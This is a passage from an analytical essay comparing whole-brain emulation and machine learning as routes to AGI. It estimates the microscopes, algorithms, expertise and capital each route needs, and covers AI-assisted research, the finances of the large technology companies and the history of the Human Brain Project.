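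Emulation developers could try to combine the two routes by training an ordinary neural network to imitate a finished emulation. This might work well for a few seconds of behaviour at a time. Imitating changes in someone's beliefs over years would be much harder, since the emulation would have to run through years of experience to provide the training data. The trained network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

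### Microscopes for scanning

Emulation projects can use the same computers as the AI industry, but no other industry needs thousands of microscopes that can resolve synapses. The number of microscopes required depends on how much tissue each one can image in a year.

For electron microscopy, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest instruments could image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres in about four years, or 80 microscope-years. This is a projection. It assumes that all twenty run day and night at 200 million image points per second, the top of their effective range, and no one has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in this way. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres is 2,400 times larger, so

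$$80 \times 2{,}400 \approx 190{,}000 \text{ microscope-years}.$$

LICONN, an expansion microscopy method, took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue, measured before expansion. At that speed, one microscope running all year would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
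|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 1.35 | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with 56 times faster optics | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

The electron microscopes record about 12 times as many image points per second as LICONN did, but they cover tissue only about five times faster. The projection for the electron microscopes uses smaller points, so the same amount of tissue takes more points to cover.

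Many people interested in emulation prefer expansion microscopy because of the last row, which combines a speed and a resolution that nobody has yet achieved together. Light-sheet microscopes already record image points 56 times faster than LICONN's microscope did, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons. The estimate of 16,000 microscope-years holds only if engineers can reach LICONN's resolution at that speed. At half the speed, the work would take 32,000 microscope-years.

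It also covers only one pass over the tissue. If each pass shows four to six kinds of molecule, labelling 20 kinds would take four or five passes and up to 80,000 microscope-years. The number of kinds a model needs could therefore affect how much hardware is needed as much as the choice of microscope does.

Handling the images looks easier. Imaging a human brain at 10 nanometres in every direction produces about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ points. At two bytes each, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing, reducing the total to about 19 exabytes. A scan lasting one year would then produce about 5 terabits per second, well within what large data centres handle. The compression has to happen at the microscopes, however, because 600 terabits per second of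 raw data would be very hard to move.

A team could use fewer microscopes by scanning for longer, for example 3,200 of the faster kind over five years. That is probably more than ten years of current production, if the forum calculation is right that manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. These microscopes are fairly simple machines, built from lasers, lenses, cameras and moving stages, so a manufacturer with a large enough order could presumably expand production quickly. Electron microscopes are far harder to mass-produce. A scan with them would take 190,000 microscope-years, so finishing in five years would require 38,000 microscopes. Only a handful of facilities now have several of the fast kind.

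## Estimating the algorithms and expertise each route needs

A team with enough money can buy chips and, given time, microscopes, but it can't buy an idea that nobody has had, and it may struggle to hire people with a skill that few laboratories teach. To judge how serious such a gap is, we can ask whether doubling the spending on the team's existing methods would predictably improve the results. If it would, money can close the gap, but if nobody could say what to spend the money on, an idea is missing.

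### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency is a rough measure of progress in machine learning methods. It compares the training compute developers need now to reach a given level of ability with what they needed before. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with a fifth of the compute, efficiency has risen fivefold. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

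Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score $S$ for each model. They assumed that

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

where $C$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated $k$ from three families of Llama models, since Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

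$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

This depends heavily on $k$. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. An earlier paper by Ho and others, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about 3.

### Why some estimates are ten times higher

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls. For each of a series of scores on a popular index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year. A weighted average across the lines, with weights he chose himself, gave about 60-fold per year.

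Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the first model to reach an ability can help train its successors. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers, and the large model's training doesn't count towards the small one's compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. Scher's models also include many that reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

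The higher estimates also rest on very little data. Each of Scher's trend lines includes only two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result was driven by two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold per year, and the median was still 16. The critic's forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold reduction over the following year, which Scher also considered quite likely.

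So most of the disagreement is about which question to answer. Someone planning the next record-breaking model should probably assume 3- to 6-fold per year, and someone asking when a smaller company could match today's best model should assume 10- to 20-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, which counts post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Time for it to fall tenfold |
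|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, without distilled models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

#### How much of this is new ideas

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold per year, methods would have improved about a million-fold in that time, but Epoch AI points out that the two designs aren't that different. Much of the gain probably came from better data. Some came from old ideas that save more compute at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at $10^{15}$ FLOP, but 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A developer who discovered nothing new would still see efficiency rise by training bigger models. The experiments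 stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the claim about modern models requires extrapolating to $10^{23}$.

If this is right, developers can't substitute better algorithms for compute as easily as the yearly figures suggest. A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers with small budgets might not have recognised them.

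Algorithmic efficiency also can't show how many ideas are still missing for AGI, because it measures the compute needed for abilities that some model already has. Efficiency could rise tenfold every year even if current methods could never produce some ability that AGI needs.

### How fast methods spread

Developers learn each other's methods by reading papers, studying open models, distilling stronger models and hiring each other's staff. The first two are nearly free. DeepSeek and the K2 Team, for example, have published enough detail for a competent team to copy most of what they did. Distillation needs only access to a stronger model's answers, but it mainly helps a developer catch up, because the new model learns from abilities the stronger one already has. New hires know things that companies leave out of their papers, such as which experiments failed.

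Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared methods from private ones. They compared the training compute and test scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods they studied, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold per year.

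They also found that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. But Mertens and colleagues count training on a teacher model's output as part of a company's "secret sauce", and Microsoft's small Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage therefore probably comes from compute that another developer used. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same company, so hiring its staff wouldn't guarantee its best results.

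Private methods matter least at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to training compute. The leading companies' models also perform similarly. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to four or five months of progress. A well-funded newcomer to machine learning can therefore get most of the known methods cheaply, but will still need the compute to use them.

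### The algorithms emulation still lacks

Spending twice as much on tracing neurons would help, because researchers know how to improve it. Software such as PATHFINDER already does most of the tracing, and more training data and better images should reduce the remaining errors. Reaching the accuracy a human brain requires could still take years.

Three other problems do not pass: inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, finding rules for lasting plasticity and neuromodulators, and deciding which details a model can leave out. Each could contain many separate problems. For example, the rule for one type of neuron might hold for every type, or researchers might have to work out hundreds of rules.

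Protein folding is an encouraging precedent for emulation. For decades, biologists couldn't reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence, until DeepMind trained a network called AlphaFold to do it. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, while emulation has only a handful of datasets that pair the activity of neurons with detailed scans of the same cells. With enough paired data, machine learning might quickly produce the algorithm that emulation lacks, so the main shortage may be of data.

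Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals. Researchers would collect activity, structure and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies, then test which details a model needs. Emulation could also use its own measure of algorithmic efficiency, such as the number of recorded neurons a method needs to predict the behaviour of unrecorded ones to a fixed accuracy. If that number fell steadily, funders could extrapolate the trend instead of relying on expert opinion, as they have to now.

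### How many experts there are, and what they earn

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Including overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000.

No equally careful count exists for frontier AI, but lists of contributors give a rough idea. Google's July 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family of models lists more than 3,000 people, at least six times as many as the entire core field of emulation. Many of those listed probably contributed only part of their time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is a better guide to how many people a strong model needs. It lists about 200, including people who labelled data and handled business matters. An emulation project might need a similar number or more, but would have to recruit them from a far smaller pool.

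Pay differs even more at the top. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. A new postdoctoral researcher on the US National Institutes of Health pay scale earned about $62,000 that year. Comparing a few top recruits with beginners is unfair, but the gap shows why a neuroscientist who can train large networks might leave for an AI company.

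It also means emulation experts are cheap to employ. At an assumed $200,000 each per year, employing all 500 would cost $100 million a year, about as much as one of the bonuses Altman described. A funder could easily afford to double their pay, but adding another 500 experts would take longer.

The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that more neuroscientists now come from mathematics and physics than in past decades, a background that suits modelling. It also describes cancelled grants and fewer new ones in the United States, which worry early-career scientists in particular. A funder that offered stable jobs now could probably hire good people who would otherwise leave research. Zanichelli and colleagues argue for long-term funding of this kind at focused research organisations and start-ups, which suit large engineering projects better than university laboratories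 do.

#### Skills that code can't carry

A programmer can copy another team's training code in seconds and find out within hours whether it runs. Preparing brain tissue takes longer to learn, even with a written protocol, because researchers need practice to recognize a well-fixed brain and to know how a swollen gel behaves when lifted. Feedback is also slow, since a mistake in fixation may become obvious only months later, when software tries to trace the neurons. Someone who prepares two brains a month and learns the outcome three months later gets few chances in a year to correct their technique.

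This is probably why researchers needed hundreds of attempts to get both a recording and a scan from one larval zebrafish. It also limits how fast money can expand the field, since new staff must learn from the few people who already have the skill, which takes those people away from their own work.

Machine learning also requires skills of this kind. Engineers learn to rescue an unstable training run mostly by dealing with one, and few organisations can afford runs large enough to learn this from. But the software logs each run in detail, so a newcomer can study a failure afterwards, whereas a ruined brain sample may leave no trace of what went wrong.

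### AI as a substitute for experts

AI companies now use their own models for part of their research. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still needed human intervention on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it succeeded at.

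The companies chose these measures and reported the results themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The measures also aren't comparable with each other. A model can write most of the code while people make all the important decisions, and neither company's figures measure how much faster research has become. In a small independent check, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

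Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how far such automation can go. Suppose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. Even if AI's work were unlimited and free, total research output could not exceed

$$R_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is what the human researchers would produce alone, and $\sigma$ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli uses $\sigma = 0.61$. If Anthropic's 26% were the true value of $\alpha$, which is generous because people still supervise that work, research could speed up at most 2.2-fold. At 80%, the limit would be 62-fold. The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore matter enormously.

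Tadepalli then asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. For this to happen, AI must take over new tasks quickly enough, and the compute it needs for its existing tasks must fall quickly enough. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which estimates differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration never sustained itself with the slowest fifth of rates, but it did 85% of the time with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held. Another weakness in the data, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that most estimates assume a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

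#### Which emulation steps AI could speed up

The same formula suggests that emulation would gain less. More tracing can't make up for badly preserved tissue, so $\sigma$ should be close to zero for much of the work, and the limit becomes $L/(1-\alpha)$. Automating half the tasks would then at most double output, and automating 80% would raise it at most fivefold.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
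|---|---|---|
| Recording activity | Designing experiments, controlling microscopes and analysing the results | Animals have to grow, behave and learn at their own pace. |
| Fixing, cutting and swelling tissue | Choosing which protocol to try next | People or robots have to handle each sample, and the chemistry has its own speed. |
| Imaging | Spotting faults during the scan | Each microscope can image only so much tissue a day. |
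| Tracing | Almost all of the work | People have to verify a sample of the results. |
| Modelling and fitting | Writing simulators and testing many equations | No amount of fitting replaces a missing measurement. |
| Finding rules for plasticity | Searching for rules that match the data | Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. |

AI would help emulation most with the computational steps, which already have the best tools. It could also design laboratory robots or better microscopes, but someone would still have to build and test them. Even if AI did all the intellectual work of the 500 specialists, tissue and instruments would still limit the project's progress. Nearly all AI research, by contrast, happens on computers, so the main remaining limit there would be compute.

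### What neuroscience has given AI

Machine learning has clearly helped emulation, most of all by tracing neurons. Neuroscience has also helped machine learning, but how much is harder to measure. The artificial neuron began as a simplified biological one. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, drew on studies of the visual cortex in cats. Reinforcement learning borrowed from experiments on how animals learn from rewards, and it later helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine neurons.

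More recent progress has drawn much less on neuroscience. In the breakdown Epoch AI cites, most of the efficiency gained between the older networks and modern transformers came from adopting the transformer and from finding a better balance between model size and training data. Engineers developed the transformer while working on machine translation, and DeepMind found the better balance through its work on scaling laws. Better training data, the other big source of progress, also came from outside neuroscience.

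Neuroscience may have contributed little recently because it doesn't yet have much theory that AI developers can use. The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) quotes a Stanford review of emerging technologies that describes the understanding of how neural circuits work as "still limited to only a few areas of the brain". This understanding could improve as connectomes become available, and some people worry that partial emulations would then speed up AI. Judging by the past decade, though, an AI developer would probably gain more from hiring another engineer than another neuroscientist.

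### Training models on brain recordings

Developers could also use brain data without understanding the brain. *WBE and DRL*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes an approach between machine learning and emulation, which he credits to an online commenter called starspawn0. Developers would train an ordinary network to imitate what many brains have in common, rather than copy one brain.

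For example, researchers show a set of pictures to many people while recording their brain activity. They then train a network to classify the pictures and, at the same time, to produce internal activity that resembles the recordings. In simple terms, training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{brain}}$$

where the first loss measures errors on the task, the second measures how far the network's activity is from the brain's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one counts. A label such as "cat" gives the network a single fact about a picture, while a recording might also show which other pictures the brain treats as similar. Gwern hopes this would help networks learn from fewer examples, as people do. Eye tracking could work in the same way, by showing a network which part of a road a driver considers important.

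The proposal is relatively cheap to try because it needs no connectome and no dead tissue. Gwern concedes that these methods don't necessarily beat the best conventional ones, and suspects that using more ordinary data usually works better. This has been the main pattern in machine learning since he wrote. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the IBM researcher Takuya Ito calls the cost and difficulty of collecting brain recordings a central constraint. The article also describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model that predicts how people's brains respond to films, speech and text, including some people whose data it wasn't trained on. However, TRIBE v2 is a tool for studying brains, and its accuracy doesn't show that brain data would make an AI system more capable.

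#### Stanford's digital brain

The largest new attempt to collect such data began in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford University plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

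Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains how the team records participants' brain activity while they watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner locates the activity to about a millimetre by measuring blood flow and oxygen, and a second machine times it to the millisecond by measuring magnetic fields. The team will train one model on both kinds of recording and on behaviour, then test it on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models. The team promises to release the data and models to researchers.

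If half the hours go to MRI, with one image per second and one point per cubic millimetre, the scanner will produce about $3 \times 10^{13}$ numbers, close to the number of tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The recordings contain far less information than this count suggests, because the values at neighbouring points and in successive seconds are very similar.

The project's boldest idea is that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, will reveal activity at a finer resolution than either machine can measure, comparable to that of electrodes inside the brain. This might work for large patterns of activity that are similar across people. It almost certainly won't recover the activity of single neurons, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of them, and a huge number of different firing patterns would produce the same measurement.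 The resulting model would simulate average human brain activity without being based on a wiring diagram.

Testing such a model is also easier in mice. The Sociable reports that Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli described designing patterns of activity in a digital twin of a mouse's brain, then writing them into the real brain with lasers to change what the mouse perceives. The human project can't do this kind of perturbation test with its scanners, which only record brain activity.

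AI developers could test whether brain data is worth buying by training the same network three times with the same compute: once with the Stanford recordings, once with those recordings shuffled between stimuli, and once with ordinary data that cost as much to collect. The brain data would be worth buying if the first network learned new tasks from clearly fewer examples than the other two.

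## Estimating the capital and who will supply it

Once we know how many chips, microscopes and people a route needs, we can work out roughly what it will cost. For wages and materials, the cost is the quantity times the price. Equipment usually outlasts a project, so the project should bear only the part of its life that it uses up:

$$\text{equipment cost} = \text{purchase price} \times \frac{\text{machine-years used}}{\text{lifetime in years}}$$

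Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on machine learning because they expect to earn the money back from customers. Whole-brain emulation has almost no customers, so it depends mostly on funders interested in the science.

### What a frontier training run costs

The rent for an AI chip already covers its purchase price, power and cooling, so the simplest estimate multiplies chip-hours by rent. Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's speed per chip and $2 an hour,

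$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(3.4 \times 10^{14}) \times 3{,}600} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{8}\text{ chip-hours}, \qquad (4.1 \times 10^{8}) \times \$2 \approx \$820\text{ million}.$$

The run used about $40 million of electricity, or 5% of the rent, if each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and power cost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models, while energy made up only 2 to 6%. Staff costs at those shares would add roughly $330 to $790 million to Grok 4's bill, for a total of $1.2 to $1.6 billion. The real total was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the chips used for experiments before the final run.

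The chip cost of the largest training run has risen about 3.3-fold per year, because training compute has grown 5-fold per year while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.5-fold.

However, a single large training run takes up only a small part of a leading developer's computing budget. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 9% of that, with the rest going on experiments, other training and answering customers' requests.

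### What the largest technology companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiles the four companies' capital spending forecasts, and *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) lists what each spent on property and equipment in the first nine months of the year.

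| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October | Spent, January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $176 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $497 billion |

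The forecasts come from the companies themselves, except for Microsoft's January figure, which is an outside estimate. Fitzgerald gives a higher figure for spending over the nine months, more than $515 billion, probably because he also counts some leased equipment. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

### How one generation of models pays for the next

Until Anthropic prepared to go public, outsiders had to estimate a leading laboratory's revenue from leaks and occasional company statements. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's filing shows revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to September 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

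OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at over $20 billion for 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the figure was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI didn't confirm it.

A better model brings in more customers, and their payments help buy the chips for its successor. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high. It made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion.

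Whether Anthropic is profitable overall depends on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it is, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The filing shows an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. About 90% of the net loss is an accounting charge that arose mainly because Anthropic's value went up.

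Profits are still a small part of the feedback. Revenue growth matters more because investors respond to it by providing far more money than the business earns. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, about two and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

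Revenue has to grow by about 35% per quarter to keep up with a training cost that rises 3.3-fold per year. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, and the company has told investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower. Once growth falls below 35%, the largest training runs will either have to grow more slowly or take up a rising share of the company's money.

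### Will the spending pay off?

To recover their 2026 spending of about $730 billion over five years, the four technology companies would need $146 billion a year after running costs, ignoring interest. Similar spending in 2027 would double that. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. Adding the reported figure for OpenAI gives about $137 billion a year, before either company's costs.

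The companies are also running out of spare cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had a free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. (Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending.)

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and exceed the available cash by $163 billion. The bank seems to assume that the companies' operations will bring in about $1 trillion. The four companies in the table brought in $498 billion in nine months, a rate of about $660 billion a year and only 24% more than the year before. Unless the bank also counted other companies, the gap could be considerably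 larger.

The older businesses that pay for this investment are growing more slowly. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and that AI features have made Google's search engine less profitable.

Suppliers of computing also fund some of the demand for it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $417 billion to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz's figure), presumably because they count different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company would go bankrupt if it bought capacity for 10-fold yearly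 growth and got 5-fold growth.

Optimists can point to the growth of the cloud businesses, which rent out the new computers. In the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% and Amazon's AWS by 39%. Google's cloud sales more than doubled, and its operating income from them more than tripled. These businesses have many customers besides Anthropic and OpenAI, so comparing the spending with those two laboratories' revenue alone is too pessimistic. The four companies' operating cash flow also still covered their capital spending over the nine months, though by only $1.3 billion.

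This reply is convincing about present demand but weaker about the long-term commitments, because they depend on growth that has not happened yet and part of the cloud growth is Anthropic spending investors' money. Shareholders could easily lose a lot even if AI keeps improving.

Losses would probably delay the machine learning route to AGI. The data centres would still exist after a crash, and bankrupt owners would have to sell or rent them out cheaply. The money already raised would also last a while. The money Anthropic held in June would pay the chip rent for about 160 training runs the size of Grok 4's, if the company spent it on nothing else.

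### Budgets for an emulation

Nobody publishes a total for emulation funding, but a rough estimate is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, the four technology companies spend about $83 million an hour. Schons (2025) estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the world spent about $8 billion in ten years on the wider field of basic neuroscience, excluding medical research, and that Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

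In the same guide, Schons breaks down the cost of emulating a brain of up to a million neurons, such as an insect's:

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| A connectome with labelled molecules | $1 million |
| 50 whole-brain recordings, including perturbations | $25 million |
| Connectomes to match the recordings | $50 million |
| Virtual body and experiments on neuromodulators | $10 million |
| Further experiments on how synapses grow and disappear | No estimate |
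| Further experiments on how neuromodulators interact | No estimate |
| Computers | Negligible |
| Buffer | $15 million |
| Total | About $100 million |

The total is probably too low, because it counts the two items without an estimate as zero, and they include some of the least understood parts of the brain. It also includes only $1 million for each connectome. At the recent price of about $14 million for a fly, 50 of them would cost $700 million. The budget is therefore enough only if software does nearly all the proofreading. Schons expects that to happen within a few years, and proposes spending another $5 to $50 million on it.

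Schons gives only order-of-magnitude estimates for larger brains: about $1 billion for the first convincing mouse emulation and tens of billions for the first human one. Both assume that the insect emulation has already succeeded. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer than he expects and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

#### The human figure doesn't add up

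Schons's essay also extrapolates from the mouse connectome to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. A human emulation needs a connectome and much else, so if that estimate is right, the emulation would cost more than tens of billions. Even $100 billion looks low, because his guide puts the first mouse connectome at $200–300 million, and multiplying by 1,000, as he does, gives $200–300 billion.

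The likely explanation is that the extrapolation uses today's equipment prices, while the figure for the whole emulation assumes that imaging will get much cheaper by the 2040s. The number of microscopes shows how much this matters. According to Schons's guide, a new light microscope costs $0.5 to $1 million. Suppose each one lasts five years:

- At the speed researchers have demonstrated with expansion microscopy, a human brain takes 900,000 microscope-years, or $90–180 billion of equipment.
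- With optics 56 times faster at the same price, it takes 16,000 microscope-years, or $1.6–3.2 billion.
- Five passes with the faster optics, to label more kinds of molecule, take 80,000 microscope-years, or $8–16 billion.

So tens of billions is a reasonable budget if engineers can combine the faster optics with the resolution needed to trace neurons. If they can't, $100 billion or more is the better estimate. Wages, chemicals and data storage would add to all three figures.

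### What an emulation project could sell

Schons suggests several uses for emulations of less than a whole human brain. Drug researchers could try treatments on a model before testing them on animals, and choose which neurons to target when treating mental illness. Engineers could copy the methods that let a fly navigate on very little energy. A honeybee model might help protect crops, and a mosquito model might help fight malaria.

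These uses are real but hard to build a business on. In drug testing, for example, the emulation has to compete with a living mouse. Just storing the synapses of the detailed mouse model takes about 60 H100s, which together rent for $120 an hour, so a 90-day experiment on one simulated animal would cost about $260,000. A real laboratory mouse costs tens of dollars plus upkeep. Researchers can restart an emulation from the same state and read every neuron, which would be very useful for some questions. But most drugs act on particular molecules, so the model would also have to reproduce how those molecules behave. Schons himself doesn't expect emulations to replace laboratory tests.

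A company can sell research tools, such as microscopes, tracing software and tissue preparation, without a finished emulation, but the main customers are laboratories funded by grants. A company that captured a tenth of the world's basic neuroscience spending would earn about $80 million a year, less than Anthropic's revenue in half a day.

Machine learning can also bring in revenue sooner. A language model slightly better than the previous one can earn money as soon as it is released. Half a connectome, or an emulation that drifts into abnormal activity after a minute, earns almost nothing, so investors in emulation would have to wait years without knowing whether the final product will work.

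Schons makes a better case for public money. He compares emulation to the Human Genome Project, which cost $8 billion and, by one estimate, returned 140 times that to the economy. Most of that return went to people who hadn't paid for the project, so it gives governments, but not investors, a reason to fund basic biology. The comparison is also too favorable to emulation, because the genome project's scientists already knew how to sequence DNA when they started and mainly had to make it faster and cheaper.

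Governments have paid for projects on this scale before. Schons puts the Human Genome Project, the CERN physics laboratory and the James Webb telescope at around $10 billion each, and the Apollo programme at $300 billion in today's money. A mouse emulation would fit within that range even if it cost ten times his estimate. A human emulation would probably need funding from several governments, or a motive as strong as the space race.

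### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Europe spent a lot on brain simulation before most of the data existed. The Blue Brain Project started in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Its leader, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. The eventual total was about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million.

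Blue Brain's researchers had no wiring diagram of the tissue they wanted to model, so they measured a sample of neurons and used software to place model neurons in a virtual block of rat cortex. They added synapses where the neurons' branches came close together, following rules based on the measurements. The resulting model, published in 2015, had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain.

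Markram argued that nobody could ever measure everything in the brain, so researchers should work out the rules of its structure from partial data and use simulation to find out what was missing. Many neuroscientists disagreed, and in 2014 more than 150 of them signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project. Hundreds more signed later. They objected to how the project was run and to its narrow focus, which had pushed out research on thinking and behaviour. Several critics also called a large-scale simulation premature, because too little was known about the brain to tell whether the model was right.

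In 2015, an independent mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced its leadership structure and put more of its effort into shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS and computers designed to run networks of spiking neurons, but it had not simulated a whole human brain. Schons credits the project with useful data and tools, but says that some of its early aims turned out to be more difficult than people had thought.

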